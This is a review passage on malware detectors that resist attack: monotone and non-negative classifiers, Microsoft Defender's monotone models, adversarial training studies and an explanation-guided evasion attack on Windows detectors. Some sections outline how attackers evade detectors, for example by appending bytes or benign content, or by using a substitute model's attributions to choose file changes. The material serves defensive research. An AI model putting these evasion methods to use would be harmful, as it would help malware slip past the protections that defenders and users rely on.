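In *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018) examined how an attacker could change each feature used by an earlier Windows malware detector. They dropped features that are easy to add or remove, such as the network addresses a program contacts, and kept those that are easy to add but hard to remove, such as the files it opens and the libraries it imports. Ransomware, for instance, can open extra files to look harmless, but it can't avoid opening the files it encrypts. This left 8 of 13 feature categories and about half of the original 200,000 features.

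Incer and colleagues first had to recode some features. An attacker can easily swap one packing tool for another, so a single feature now records whether the program uses any packer. A trusted company's digital signature is evidence that a file is harmless, and an attacker can strip a signature but can't easily obtain one. The researchers therefore reversed this feature, so it equals 1 when the company has not signed the file. Stripping a signature now raises the score, and the detector can still use this one kind of evidence that a file is harmless.

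They tested the method on 1.1 million Windows programs that VirusTotal scanned between 2011 and 2014. For each of five dates, they trained on 500,000 earlier scans and tested on the next 40,000. On average, the monotone detector caught 61.9% of malware at a 1.0% false-positive rate, and an ordinary detector caught 74.6% at 0.9%. The gap ranged from 8 to 20 percentage points across the five dates.

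Incer and colleagues call the average loss of about 13 points the cost of security. But the ordinary detector also used the features they had dropped, so this figure includes the loss from discarding half the features as well as the loss from monotonicity. They didn't attack either detector, so their claim of protection depends on the proof and on their judgement of which features are hard to remove.

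They recovered most of the loss by running both detectors and flagging a file if either one did. In one test, a monotone detector that caught 56% of malware and an ordinary one that caught 69% together caught 73%, at a false-positive rate of about 1%. The two detectors share this allowance of false positives, so each needs a stricter threshold than it would alone. With the whole allowance, the ordinary detector caught 74% on the same data and the monotone one caught 62%. An attacker limited to the easy changes in the threat model can't hide the 56% that the monotone detector catches, but may be able to hide the other 17%.

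### Non-negative networks on raw bytes

A neural network that reads a file's bytes directly has no list of features for an expert to sort. Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, constrained the weights instead. After each training step, they set every negative weight to zero. In a linear model whose features are 0 or 1, the learned constant $b$ then has to be negative, and the model flags a file only if

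$$w^\top x\ge |b|,\qquad w_i\ge 0\ \text{for every } i .$$

The model classifies a file as benign unless it has enough suspicious features. Features typical of benign files help set $|b|$ during training, but their weights fall towards zero, so they don't affect later decisions.

Fleshman and colleagues applied the constraint to MalConv, a research network that reads raw bytes, and to a linear model that looks for particular six-byte sequences. They trained both on 2 million files and tested them on 80,000. Their white-box attacker could append an unused section of any size to a malicious file.

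| Model | Clean accuracy | Malware caught, no attack | Evasion under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 94.1% | 97.2% | 95.4% |
| MalConv, non-negative | 89.4% | 88.8% | 0.6% |
| Six-byte sequences | 95.5% | 98.7% | 100% |
| Six-byte sequences, non-negative | 91.1% | 88.5% | 0% |

Adding 41 sequences was enough to disguise every file from the ordinary six-byte model. The constraint stopped this attack completely but lowered accuracy by about 4 to 5 points. The drop in accuracy understates the loss for a defender, because the share of malware missed without any attack rose from 2.8% to 11.2% for MalConv and from 1.3% to 11.5% for the other model. The published precision, recall and accuracy also imply false-positive rates of roughly 7% to 10% for all four models, far higher than the 1% that Incer and colleagues aimed for, so the two studies' detection rates aren't comparable.

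In theory, no file should have evaded the non-negative MalConv. The 0.6% that did were small files. MalConv fills the unused space after a short file with a special padding value. Malicious training files were smaller on average than benign ones, so the network learned to treat padding as slightly suspicious. Appending a section, even one of random bytes, lowered the score by replacing some of this suspicious padding. Fleshman and colleagues proposed fixing this by giving the padding value no influence.

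*Mal2GCN* (2021) reports that later studies evaded the non-negative MalConv by appending bytes. It applies the same non-negative weight constraint to a network that takes a graph of a program's function calls as input. The network resisted added benign code only when the constraint covered both the part that processes the graph and the part that classifies the result.

Fleshman and colleagues found a larger loss of accuracy in spam filtering. Adding seven words to each message got all the spam past an ordinary filter trained on a 2006 collection. A non-negative filter stopped this attack, but accuracy fell from 96.5% to 82.6%. On a 2007 collection, it fell from 99.7% to 93.6%. In *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions* (2018), Kouzemtchenko started with a fully monotone malware network and then relaxed the constraints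 to regain accuracy.

Monotonicity is also useful in detectors that watch a program as it runs. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* (2018) applies it to execution logs, so that a new line can raise the score but never lower it. Harmless activity therefore can't cancel earlier suspicious activity, and the detector never has to withdraw an alarm as the log grows.

### Microsoft's use of monotone models

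In a 2019 blog post, Microsoft said that work by Incer and colleagues had inspired it to add monotone models to the antivirus part of Defender ATP, its security product for businesses. It deployed the first ones in late 2018 and had three by the time of the post. They were logistic regressions, which are weighted sums like Drebin's, and ran in Microsoft's cloud. A customer's computer sent a description of a suspicious file, and the cloud service returned a classification. Running the models in the cloud made it harder for attackers to test new malware privately, because Microsoft could observe their attempts.

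The monotone models ran alongside ordinary ones, and another model combined the outputs of both. Microsoft described other parts of Defender, including deep learning models that analyze whole files, a system that runs suspicious files in isolation, reputation checks, expert-written rules, and small models on the customer's computer.

Microsoft acknowledged that the monotone models caught less malware overall than the ordinary ones. But one of them protected an average of 200,000 devices a month from malware that the other models missed. This is good evidence that the model was useful in a real product, though Microsoft's post doesn't include a false-positive rate or the number of these cases that involved deliberate evasion.

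One of Microsoft's examples was LockerGoga, ransomware that attackers had signed with a certificate from a trusted authority. An ordinary model may treat a valid signature as a sign that a file is harmless, but Microsoft's monotone models ignored it. Incer and colleagues had let signatures count, but only from companies they had checked by hand and that had never signed malware in their data, so a certificate obtained by impersonating a small business wouldn't have helped an attacker against their model either. Researchers had also recently attacked Cylance, a rival product, by adding text from a computer game to malware, and Microsoft expected its monotone models to stop that attack too.

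The addition-only guarantee applies to each monotone model, but not necessarily to the combined decision. If Defender blocked every file that a monotone model flagged, added content could never reverse the block. If the combining model instead weighed all the scores together, added content could lower the ordinary models' scores enough to bring the total below the threshold. The post doesn't give the monotone models' weight in the decision. It describes the service in 2019, and Microsoft may have changed the arrangement since.

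### Guarantees beyond monotonicity

In *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2021) trained research classifiers that satisfy monotonicity and four other properties. These properties hold for every possible input, including kinds of attack that appear after training, whereas researchers often check robustness only around the inputs in a test set.

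Stability means that changing one chosen feature, by any amount, can move the score by no more than a fixed limit. Sec-SVM's weight bounds achieve something close to this in a linear model. High confidence means that if the classifier assigns an input at least a 98% probability of being malicious, changing one feature that is easy for an attacker to change can't reverse the decision. Redundancy requires the attacker to change such features from at least two groups. Small neighbourhood limits how far the score can move when many features change slightly.

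The training method alternates between adding a decision tree to improve accuracy and using a solver to search for any pair of inputs that breaks a property. If the solver finds such a pair, the method adds a constraint that rules it out and retrains. If the solver shows that no such pair exists, this proves the property.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on Twitter accounts that post spam, on spam links, and on websites that secretly use visitors' computers to mine cryptocurrency. The table shows the detection rate followed by the false-positive rate, both in per cent. A dash means they didn't report a classifier with that property.

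| Property | Spam accounts | Spam links | Mining websites |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0 / 2.3 | 99.0 / 1.5 | 100 / 0.3 |
| Monotonicity | 83.2 / 3.2 | 96.3 / 3.5 | 100 / 0.3 |
| Stability | 86.0 / 2.1 | 92.9 / 3.3 | 100 / 0.3 |
| High confidence | 86.1 / 2.6 | 97.6 / 5.4 | 100 / 0.3 |
| Redundancy | 85.5 / 3.2 | – | – |
| Small neighbourhood | 83.9 / 2.5 | 97.1 / 2.8 | 100 / 0.3 |
| All specified properties | 81.6 / 2.4 | – | 100 / 3.2 |

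Most losses in detection look modest, but some increases in false positives are large. Enforcing the high-confidence property more than tripled the false-positive rate of the spam-link classifier, and enforcing four properties together raised the rate about tenfold for the mining-website classifier. Training took a median of 29 hours for the spam-account classifier and three days for the spam-link classifier, compared with about a minute for an ordinary model.

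The loss from monotonicity depends heavily on the type of model, so monotonicity itself doesn't explain all of the loss in its row. Using the monotone option in XGBoost, a standard tree-building program, Chen and colleagues detected 86.7% of spam accounts with 2.7% false positives, and 99.4% of spam links with 1.7%. Both results are close to the unconstrained ones. A linear model with non-negative weights did much worse, detecting 70.1% of spam accounts with 2.4% false positives.

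The protection monotonicity gives also depends on which features the designers constrain. For spam accounts, Chen and colleagues constrained only 6 of 15 features, and two of these, including the number of followers, can count in an account's favour. An attacker can still lower the score by buying followers, but has to pay for them. Chen and colleagues studied 6,125 advertisements for Twitter accounts on an underground forum and found that accounts with more followers cost more. The attacker can also change the nine unconstrained features, so monotonicity gives weaker protection here than in the detector of Incer and colleagues, which constrains every feature.

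### Attempts to lower the cost

Gimenez and colleagues tested how much of the protection comes from the features and how much from the constraint. They compared EMBER's features with 40 they chose by hand because attackers can't easily reduce them. For each detector, they ran eight black-box attacks on 200 malicious Windows files it had caught. The table shows their results for boosted trees. The area under the ROC curve measures detection without an attack, and robustness is the share of files that no attack disguised.

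| Features | Constraint | Area under ROC curve | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER | None | 97.5% | 75.0% |
| EMBER | Monotone | 92.7% | 73.5% |
| Hand-picked | None | 92.3% | 99.0% |
| Hand-picked | Monotone | 76.2% | 100% |

On EMBER's features, the constraint reduced detection and gave no visible protection, as expected, since additions can lower some of those features. On the hand-picked features, almost all of the measured robustness was present before the constraint was added, and adding it reduced detection performance by another 16 points. An unconstrained random forest, another model made of many trees, did better, with an area of 94.6% and robustness of 98.5%. These results favour careful feature selection over monotonicity, but only against these eight attacks, each limited to 60 seconds. The monotone detector's guarantee also covers untried additions.

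Their own method, ERDALT, uses examples of attacks to learn features suitable for a monotone network. If attackers can replace one Windows function with an equivalent one, the count of the first falls and the count of the second rises, but the sum stays the same. ERDALT looks for such combinations and feeds them to the network. It reached an area under the curve of 93.0% and robustness of 96.0%, compared with 91.6% and 82.0% for an ordinary network. Its robustness is guaranteed only if the training examples cover every way the attacker's changes can shift the features.

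Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, argue that monotone detectors lose accuracy partly because they ignore features that were unknown during training. In their Android data, 85% of the different strings in the test period never appeared in the training year. Their research detector, MalSets, uses a language model to convert every string into numbers, including strings it has never seen. A small network $\phi$ then gives each string $s$ a value on several scales. For each scale $j$, MalSets keeps only the highest value in the app, and the final score is a weighted sum:

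$$r_j=\max_{s\in S}\phi_j(s),\qquad f(S)=\sum_j w_j r_j+b,\qquad w_j\ge 0 .$$

Adding a string to the set $S$ can raise a maximum but never lower it, so the score can't fall. The network $\phi$ needs no constraint, so it can learn complicated differences between strings.

Herzog and colleagues trained MalSets on apps from 2021, updated it every month with 400 newly labelled apps, and tested it on apps from July 2022 to December 2024. They report that none of five attacks evaded it, even when the attacker could add 100 pieces of benign code, and that without an attack it performed as well as the best existing detectors. If this holds up, monotonicity doesn't always cause the 13-point loss measured in 2018. But the attacks only added content, and MalSets still can't use benign evidence. Herzog and colleagues acknowledge that a monotone detector can't distinguish malware from benign apps when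 the malware differs only in lacking something benign.

### What an analyst can learn from a monotone detector

In a monotone linear model like Microsoft's, features can only raise a file's suspicion score. An analyst can check each reason for an alert by looking for the feature in the file. A few features can also fully justify an alert. Suppose the threshold is 3, and a file has suspicious features with weights of 1.8, 1.4 and 0.3. The first two add up to 3.2, so any file containing them would trigger an alert, whatever else it contained. The suspicious features that Drebin lists don't guarantee an alert in another app, because benign features left off the list might outweigh them there.

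This makes it easier to see why the detector raised an alert, but not whether the alert is correct. A legitimate backup program may open and copy thousands of files, much as ransomware does. If a trusted company has signed it, an ordinary detector can count the signature in its favour and show this to the analyst. A detector that ignores signatures may raise a false alarm and list only the file operations in its explanation, so the analyst has to find the signature separately. The recoding by Incer and colleagues keeps this evidence in an awkward form, by counting the absence of each listed company's signature against a file. Almost every file, harmless or not, therefore has a mark against it for nearly every company on the list.

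The reasons may not look suspicious either. In one of the monotone detectors that Incer and colleagues trained, the trees most often tested for a poor reputation score from the security company Symantec, followed by the use of a packer. The third most common test was for the import of gdi32.dll, a standard Windows graphics library that many harmless programs use. An analyst can confirm in seconds that a file imports it, but will learn little from that.

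Monotonicity also doesn't make a large model readable. That detector had 1,000 trees, so an analyst would still need a post-hoc method such as SHAP. The constraint does make SHAP's results more predictable. If SHAP treats the features as independent, a yes-or-no feature can never receive a negative attribution when it is present or a positive one when it is absent. In MalSets, an analyst could trace each scale to the one string that set its value, but the scales have no obvious meaning.

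Fleshman and colleagues argue that their results weaken the trade-off between security and sparsity that Demontis and colleagues described for Android malware. Fleshman's non-negative models gave benign features a weight of zero, which made the models both sparser and more resistant to attacks that add content. A short explanation therefore needn't help an attacker who can only add content, though a detector's reliance on few features still helps one who can remove or disguise those features.

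## Adversarial training of malware detectors and its cost in accuracy

Monotone detectors resist attack because their designers restrict what the model can compute. Adversarial training instead changes the data the model learns from. A program alters training samples so that the current model misclassifies them, and the model then trains on the altered samples with their correct labels. The method comes from image classification, where researchers found that it lowered accuracy on unaltered images and, to their surprise, made the models' gradients easier to interpret. For malware detectors, the loss of accuracy ranges from none to severe, and there is little evidence on whether gradients become easier to interpret. A later section covers the method's use in phishing and intrusion detectors.

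### Training against the worst permitted change

Ordinary training minimises a model's average error on the training data. Adversarial training minimises its average error after an attacker has changed each input in the most damaging way allowed:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal D}\Bigl[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L(x+\delta,\,y;\,\theta)\Bigr].$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's parameters, such as its weights, and $(x,y)$ is an input with its correct label, drawn from the data $\mathcal D$. The loss $L$ is small when the model is confidently right and large when it is confidently wrong. $\Delta$ is the set of changes the attacker may make. The inner maximisation finds the permitted change $\delta$ with the highest loss, $\mathbb E$ averages these losses over the data, and the outer minimisation adjusts $\theta$ to reduce that average. If three permitted versions of a malicious file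 have losses of 0.1, 0.4 and 2.0, training uses the one with 2.0. If $\Delta$ allowed no changes, the formula would describe ordinary training.

For images, $\Delta$ usually allows a small change to every pixel. For detectors with yes-or-no features, it usually limits how many features may change.

For a large model, there are too many possible changes to the input to search them all, so the inner step is approximate. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeatedly takes small steps in the direction that raises the loss, moving the result back within the limit if it goes outside. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step. Adversarial retraining, a simpler variant of adversarial training, creates a batch of attacked samples, adds them to the training data and trains the model again. If this happens only once, the final model is never trained on attacks generated against it.

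### When robustness has to cost accuracy

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that adversarial robustness and accuracy can conflict however much training data there is. They constructed an artificial dataset with one strong feature, which agrees with the correct label 95% of the time, and many weak features, each only slightly correlated with the label. Averaging the weak features gives an accuracy above 99%. But an attacker who can shift every feature by a small amount can reverse the weak features' correlation with the label, while barely changing the strong feature.

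Take a classifier with 99% clean accuracy. The strong feature is misleading in 5% of cases, and the classifier errs in only 1%, so it must get at least four-fifths of those cases right by trusting the weak features. Now the attacker shifts the weak features of an input whose strong feature is correct. The result looks exactly like an unattacked input from the other class whose strong feature is misleading. The classifier trusts the weak features here too, and so gets at most a fifth of these inputs right. Its accuracy under attack is therefore at most 19%. In general, if the strong feature is right with probability $p$ and the classifier's clean error is at most $e$, its accuracy under attack is at most

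$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,e .$$

A classifier that uses only the strong feature scores 95% with or without the attack, so robustness costs about four points here.

The theorem shows that robustness and accuracy can conflict, but not that they do in malware data. The size of the conflict depends on the features and the permitted changes. If the strong feature were right 99.9% of the time, a classifier could rely on it alone and lose almost no accuracy. In image experiments, Tsipras and colleagues also found that adversarial training raised clean accuracy when training images were scarce, especially for handwritten digits, and lowered it when there were plenty.

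### The Rubik study

Several groups have tested how adversarial training affects the accuracy of malware detectors, but their results are hard to compare because they used different models, features and attacks. Bostani, Pierazzi and colleagues built a framework called Rubik to vary these choices systematically in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers* (2024). They trained more than 1,000 research models for Android malware, which took over six months.

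Bostani and colleagues used two datasets. DREBIN20 has about 150,000 apps from 2016 to 2018, and APIGraph has about 323,000 from 2012 to 2018. Roughly a tenth of each is malware. The researchers described the apps in two ways, with the 10,000 most informative Drebin features or with RAMDA, a compact set of 379 features. On each feature set, they trained a linear SVM, a decision tree and a deep neural network. They also varied how many features the training attack could change and the share of malware it altered.

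The altered samples came from four attacks. PGD and JSMA, both gradient-based, change feature values directly and may produce combinations that no working app could have. PK-Greedy, the code-transplant attack of Pierazzi and colleagues, and EvadeDroid produce realizable samples, made only with changes that a real app could undergo. PK-Greedy uses full knowledge of the detector, while EvadeDroid can only query it. Bostani and colleagues tested every hardened model with PK-Greedy and EvadeDroid.

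The table shows clean performance on DREBIN20 as F1 scores in per cent. F1 combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct. All training attacks in a row had the same limit on how many features they could change, but this limit differs between rows.

| Model and features | Ordinary training | PGD | JSMA | PK-Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, Drebin | 88.9 | 89.7 | 89.0 | 89.1 |
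| Linear SVM, Drebin | 86.1 | 72.6 | 82.5 | 85.1 |
| Decision tree, Drebin | 81.4 | 79.4 | 80.8 | 82.1 |
| Neural network, RAMDA | 82.8 | 81.5 | 81.3 | 82.6 |
| Linear SVM, RAMDA | 71.3 | 51.8 | 54.6 | 70.9 |
| Decision tree, RAMDA | 79.5 | 63.8 | 72.3 | 77.5 |

The neural networks lost at most 1.5 points, while the linear SVM lost up to 19.5. Differences of a point or less may be noise, because Bostani and colleagues note that the same model's F1 can vary between runs. They fixed the random seeds instead of averaging over repeated runs.

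Robustness is harder to compare because some models resist attacks better than others before any hardening. Bostani and colleagues therefore propose a relative measure. If $R_v$ is the percentage of attacked malware that the ordinary model still catches, and $R_h$ the percentage that the hardened model catches, then

$$R_{\mathrm{rel}}=\frac{R_h-R_v}{100-R_v}\times 100 .$$

Raising robustness from 0% to 20% closes a fifth of the remaining gap to perfect robustness, while raising it from 60% to 80% closes half.

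By this measure, hardening tended to work better on RAMDA's compact features. Of 20 neural networks trained with JSMA at different limits, 17 scored above 50% against PK-Greedy with RAMDA features, compared with 12 with Drebin features. But RAMDA is less accurate before hardening. On DREBIN20, the unhardened neural network's F1 is about 6 points lower with RAMDA features than with Drebin features.

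Altering a larger share of the training malware often made the neural networks more robust with little loss of F1. It also raised the linear SVM's robustness on Drebin features above 60%, but F1 fell markedly. Training on stronger attack samples did not reliably make models more robust. The model misclassifies PGD samples more confidently than JSMA samples, but the models trained with JSMA were more robust in half of 240 comparisons.

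The results can also change abruptly from one setting to the next. When PGD could change 50, 55 or 60 features in training, the decision tree on RAMDA caught 58.1%, 18.8% and 49.2%, respectively, of the malware altered by PK-Greedy. The linear SVM caught 75% to 78%, but its F1 was only about 51% at the nearest feature limits in the published table. A detector that flagged every app would catch all altered malware, so a robustness figure means little without the detector's performance on clean data.

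### Attack samples that no program could produce

Training a malware detector on samples that no program could produce may be useless, or even distort the model. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) found that it barely helped. Their detector had a clean accuracy of 90.60% and scored 76.25% on malware altered by AIMED, a realistic attack. Training on unrealistic samples generated by PGD raised the AIMED score only to 76.83%. Training on AIMED's own samples raised it to 95.24%, and clean accuracy rose slightly, to 91.20%.

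*How to Train your Antivirus* (Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2024) reports the same pattern in a type of model that a well-known commercial antivirus uses as one component. The antivirus maker supplied the model, and the researchers trained it on their own data, so the results don't describe the whole product. The model reads a report of what a program did when run in isolation, including the files it opened, the registry keys it changed and the Windows functions (APIs) it looked up.

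The researchers listed what an attacker could change in such a report without breaking the malware. An attacker can add any kind of entry and replace most kinds, such as file names, but can't safely replace API functions or remove anything. The researchers then had a program learn by trial and error which of these changes evaded the model, trained the model on the results, and ran this cycle 15 times. They tested the final model against a new attack program trained from scratch, which is a fairer test than reusing the old one.

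| Training | Attacks that succeed, up to 1,000 changes | Attacks that succeed, up to 2,000 changes | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.8% | 80.2% | 99.0% |
| Gradient-based samples | 72.2% | 71.8% | 99.1% |
| Feasible changes only | 0.0% | 1.6% | 99.1% |

These limits are generous, since an average report has about 1,000 entries. However, the malware came from only three families, which may be easy to recognise in many ways. The test attacker also had the same list of permitted changes as the training attacker, so the result is not evidence of robustness to other kinds of change. Nearly all the work used the reports, because altering and rerunning real programs would have taken an estimated seven years instead of 45 hours.

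Rubik's results limit the advice to train on realizable samples. Bostani and colleagues found that such samples preserved performance on clean data but often protected only against the attack that produced them. On Drebin features, a neural network trained with PK-Greedy gained 63.6% robustness against PK-Greedy and 0.3% against EvadeDroid. The same type of network trained with JSMA gained 59.3% and 48.4% against the same two attacks, even though JSMA's samples may not correspond to working apps. A team that trained and tested only with PK-Greedy would have chosen the first network and remained vulnerable to EvadeDroid, which requires far less knowledge of the classifier.

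Bostani and colleagues attribute this to the features that each attack changes. Training helped when its samples changed the same features as the later attack, regardless of how realistic the samples were. This overlap is more likely with only 379 features. On RAMDA, a neural network trained with EvadeDroid resisted both attacks.

Realizable samples are also slow to make. The realistic attacks need more than 200 seconds per sample, while PGD and JSMA need less than a tenth of a second. Bostani and colleagues cut the time for realistic attacks to about one second by precomputing how each possible transplant would change an app's features, but one pass through the training data with PK-Greedy still took about 15 hours.

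### Avoidable and unavoidable losses

A loss of accuracy is unavoidable when altered malware and harmless files have identical features. If 2% of harmless files have the same features as malware that an attacker could produce, a detector that catches all such malware must also flag those 2%. A larger model or more training can't help, so the defender needs either new features or evidence that real attackers can't make those changes.

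Much of the loss in the Rubik study was avoidable. With Drebin features, the linear SVM's F1 fell from 86.1% to 76.2% when PGD could change 65 features, but the neural network's stayed at 88.9% even when PGD could change 80. When a linear model lowers a feature's weight to resist an attack, that feature also becomes less useful for classifying ordinary apps, whereas a neural network can treat a feature differently depending on what else the app contains.

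Unrealistic attack samples seem to explain much of the SVM's loss of accuracy too. With 100 permitted changes, PGD training reduced its F1 by 13.5 points and PK-Greedy training by 1.0. Bostani and colleagues suggest that impossible samples make the two classes overlap artificially, so the model gives up accuracy to defend against malware that can't exist. But after PK-Greedy training, the SVM was also far less robust than the neural network, and its F1 may have dropped so little partly because the training barely changed the model. A fair comparison would measure the loss of accuracy at equal robustness.

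Weak features can cause accuracy losses in adversarial training that better features would prevent. The antivirus model of Tsingenopoulos and colleagues at first relied heavily on file names, which attackers can change at will. It kept its accuracy after adversarial training because the reports it analyzed also contained evidence that attackers couldn't replace. Without that evidence, the same training would necessarily have reduced its accuracy.

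Some apparent accuracy gains from adversarial training need the same scrutiny. Lobascio, Andresini and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training to Improve Accuracy and Robustness*, retrained a research detector for Windows malware on FGSM samples, and its clean accuracy rose from 91.90% to 93.77%. The retrained detector caught 88.5% of the malware, up from 84.2%, but the published figures imply that its false-positive rate also rose, from about 0.3% to 0.9%. All the added samples were malware, which would encourage a model to flag more files. Lowering the original detector's threshold might have had much the same effect. *RoMA* (2025), which trains a model to attribute malware from its raw bytes, also reports better results with and without attacks.

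### Whether robust detectors have clearer explanations

Tsipras and colleagues noticed that the gradients of ordinary image classifiers look like noise, while those of adversarially trained ones show recognisable parts of the picture. They reasoned that training a model to withstand pixel changes too small for people to notice makes it rely on features that people can see.

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, looked for a mathematical reason. A saliency map is the gradient of the score $f$, displayed as an image. They defined its alignment with the input as

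$$\alpha(x)=\frac{|\langle x,\nabla f(x)\rangle|}{\|\nabla f(x)\|},$$

where $\langle x,\nabla f(x)\rangle$ multiplies each input value by its slope and adds up the results. For a linear score with no constant term, $\alpha(x)$ equals the distance from $x$ to the decision boundary, and so the size of the smallest change that alters the decision. For neural networks the match is only approximate. Etmann and colleagues trained networks with different levels of robustness by penalising steep gradients. On ImageNet photographs, median alignment rose with median robustness, while on handwritten digits it levelled off.

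They also warn against treating alignment as interpretability. The sum in the formula adds up the Gradient\*Input attributions described earlier. In a linear detector, one file can have a higher alignment than another even though both have the same gradient. The warning matters for malware because people can read a photograph's gradient by recognising a dog in it, but the gradient for a list of 2,381 file properties doesn't form a picture they could recognise.

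*Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) cites evidence that adversarial training makes image classifiers' saliency maps sparser, concentrating attribution on shapes and contours. (It also cites a 2026 finding that the training can reduce the maps' "output-side stability".) The effect on sparsity may reverse for malware detectors, since Sec-SVM became robust by spreading its weights across features. The difference may come from what the attacker can do. Against a linear model, an attacker who can shift every feature by up to $\varepsilon$ lowers the score by at most $\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$, so robust training keeps the total absolute weight small and tends to drop weak features. Sec-SVM's attacker can change only a limited number of features, so a few heavy weights are the main danger.

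Tests on security data are few and indirect. Lobascio and colleagues compared SHAP values for malicious files before and after retraining the detector. Afterwards the values fell in narrower ranges with fewer outliers, but they left open what this means for the explanations. The most influential features had been "Data Directory 9" and "Imports 103". After retraining, "Header Info 11" was the most influential in nearly every test, but an analyst would find none of these labels informative.

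Tsingenopoulos and colleagues used a tool that finds the smallest part of a report that the model still classifies the same way. Before adversarial training, these parts consisted largely of files. Afterward, files appeared less often, while registry keys, API functions and executed commands became more important. These entries reveal more about what a program does than an arbitrary file name would, so the explanations may be more useful to an analyst, but the researchers didn't ask any analysts.

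### A detector for card-stealing scripts

Magecart attacks add a malicious script to an online shop's pages to steal customers' card details. *Adversarially Robust and Interpretable Magecart Malware Detection* (Pereira, Gouveia and colleagues, 2025) describes a research detector built from private logs of scripts running on real shops. A behaviour automaton, a set of states linked by permitted steps, compares each script's sequence of actions with known malicious patterns and adds up risk weights. The detector combines the automaton's output with features such as how often and how early each behaviour occurs. The researchers trained nine standard models on the 60 most useful features.

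The researchers altered samples with five attack methods and added them to the training data. They then attacked the test data with whichever of these methods applied to the model. The table gives accuracy, then the share of malicious scripts caught, both in per cent. HopSkipJump only queries the model, while A2PM tailors its changes to the model.

| Model | No attack | HopSkipJump | A2PM |
|---|---|---|---|
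| SVM | 99.6 / 96.2 | 99.7 / 95.2 | 95.9 / 6.3 |
| Logistic regression | 99.3 / 90.4 | 99.5 / 93.7 | 96.1 / 14.3 |
| Random forest | 99.4 / 88.1 | 96.3 / 14.3 | 96.9 / 28.6 |
| Decision tree | 99.2 / 86.2 | 95.3 / 0.0 | 95.3 / 0.0 |

Judging by the reported figures, the attacked test sets had 63 malicious scripts among about 1,495, so a program that flagged nothing would be 95.8% accurate. Under A2PM, the SVM was 95.9% accurate but caught only 4 of the 63 malicious scripts. It performed well against the other attacks, catching 84% of malicious scripts under PGD, but these results don't support the paper's conclusion that the models were consistently robust. Pereira and colleagues don't report how the same models would perform without adversarial training, so its contribution is unknown. They also don't show that working scripts could produce the altered features.

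To explain a decision, SHAP ranks the features behind it, the automaton lists the risky steps it matched, and a language model, LLaMA-4 Scout, turns both into a short text. In the paper's example, the model gave a script a 99.66% probability of being malicious and the automaton found a complete match. SHAP gave most weight to setting callbacks, adding event handlers and sending data, all of which are also common in legitimate scripts.

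Pereira and colleagues displayed this explanation but didn't evaluate whether the text was faithful to the SHAP values and the automaton's output, or whether it helped anyone reach a better decision. They also showed no explanation for a script altered to evade the detector, so it's unclear whether the text would give a reader any hint that the detector had missed something.

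## An evasion attack on a Windows malware detector guided by explanations

An attacker who wants to change a piece of malware as little as possible can use attributions to decide what to change first. Rosenberg and colleagues attacked a Windows malware detector this way and disguised about a third of the malware it had caught. Their warning about interpretable classifiers, mentioned earlier, goes further than this experiment supports, because the attacker never saw an explanation from the target detector.

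### The attacker explains a model of their own

The attack targeted EMBER's research baseline, the set of 100 decision trees described earlier. Rosenberg and colleagues trained it on 600,000 files from the second edition of EMBER, which has 2,381 features per file, and it reached 97.57% accuracy.

The attacker doesn't know the target's model type or training files, but can guess some of the features it uses, since many Windows detectors use similar file properties. The attacker trains a substitute model, here a neural network with two hidden layers of 128 units, on labelled files. For each malicious file, an attribution method ranks the features by influence on the substitute's decision. The attacker works through the features that are easy to change, tries a few prepared values for each, and keeps the value that gives the lowest malice score. The attack stops when the target labels the file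 benign.

Rosenberg and colleagues classify this as an attack that needs only the target's verdicts, but they don't specify whether the score that guides the choice of values comes from the substitute or from the target. If it comes from the target, the attacker knows much more than the target's verdicts.

They made only changes that should leave the program working, such as to header values that Windows ignores when it runs the file and to the mix of printable characters. They argue from the file format that these changes are safe, but do not report running the altered malware.

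### Transferability of explainability

The attack can work only if the features that matter to the substitute also matter to the target. Rosenberg and colleagues call this "transferability of explainability", meaning that two different models trained on similar data and features should give similar attributions for the same file. In the better-known transferability of attacks, an altered file that fools one model also fools another. Here only the ranking of features has to transfer, and the attacker still has to work out how to change the file.

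To compare two rankings, they used Kendall's tau, which looks at every pair of features and checks whether both models put them in the same order. If $P$ pairs agree, $Q$ pairs disagree, and there are no ties,

$$\tau=\frac{P-Q}{P+Q}.$$

A value of 1 means identical rankings, and unrelated rankings give values near 0. Suppose one model ranks four features A, B, C, D and another ranks them A, B, D, C. Five of the six pairs are in the same order, so $\tau=(5-1)/6\approx0.67$. Swapping A and B instead would also give 0.67, though it would matter more to an attacker who changes only the top few features. A weighted version counts swaps near the top of the list more heavily, giving 0.81 when the last two features are swapped and 0.52 when the first two are.

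The table shows the weighted value, then the ordinary value, for three levels of attacker knowledge. In the second and third columns, the target and substitute models trained on separate halves of the training files. In the third, each model also used a random half of the features, and the two models shared 32% of all features.

| Attribution method | Same files and features | Different files | Different files and features |
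|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.998 / 0.991 | 0.969 / 0.832 | 0.928 / 0.660 |
| SHAP | 0.997 / 0.989 | 0.981 / 0.889 | 0.934 / 0.682 |
| Random ranking | 0.114 / 0.001 | 0.123 / 0.013 | 0.018 / 0.007 |

Two other methods, which pass the score back through a network's layers, gave similar results. The agreement is remarkably high for a neural network and a set of decision trees, but it calls for caution because decision trees have neither the slopes that Integrated Gradients needs nor the layers that the other two methods need. Rosenberg and colleagues don't explain how they obtained rankings for the target from any of the three.

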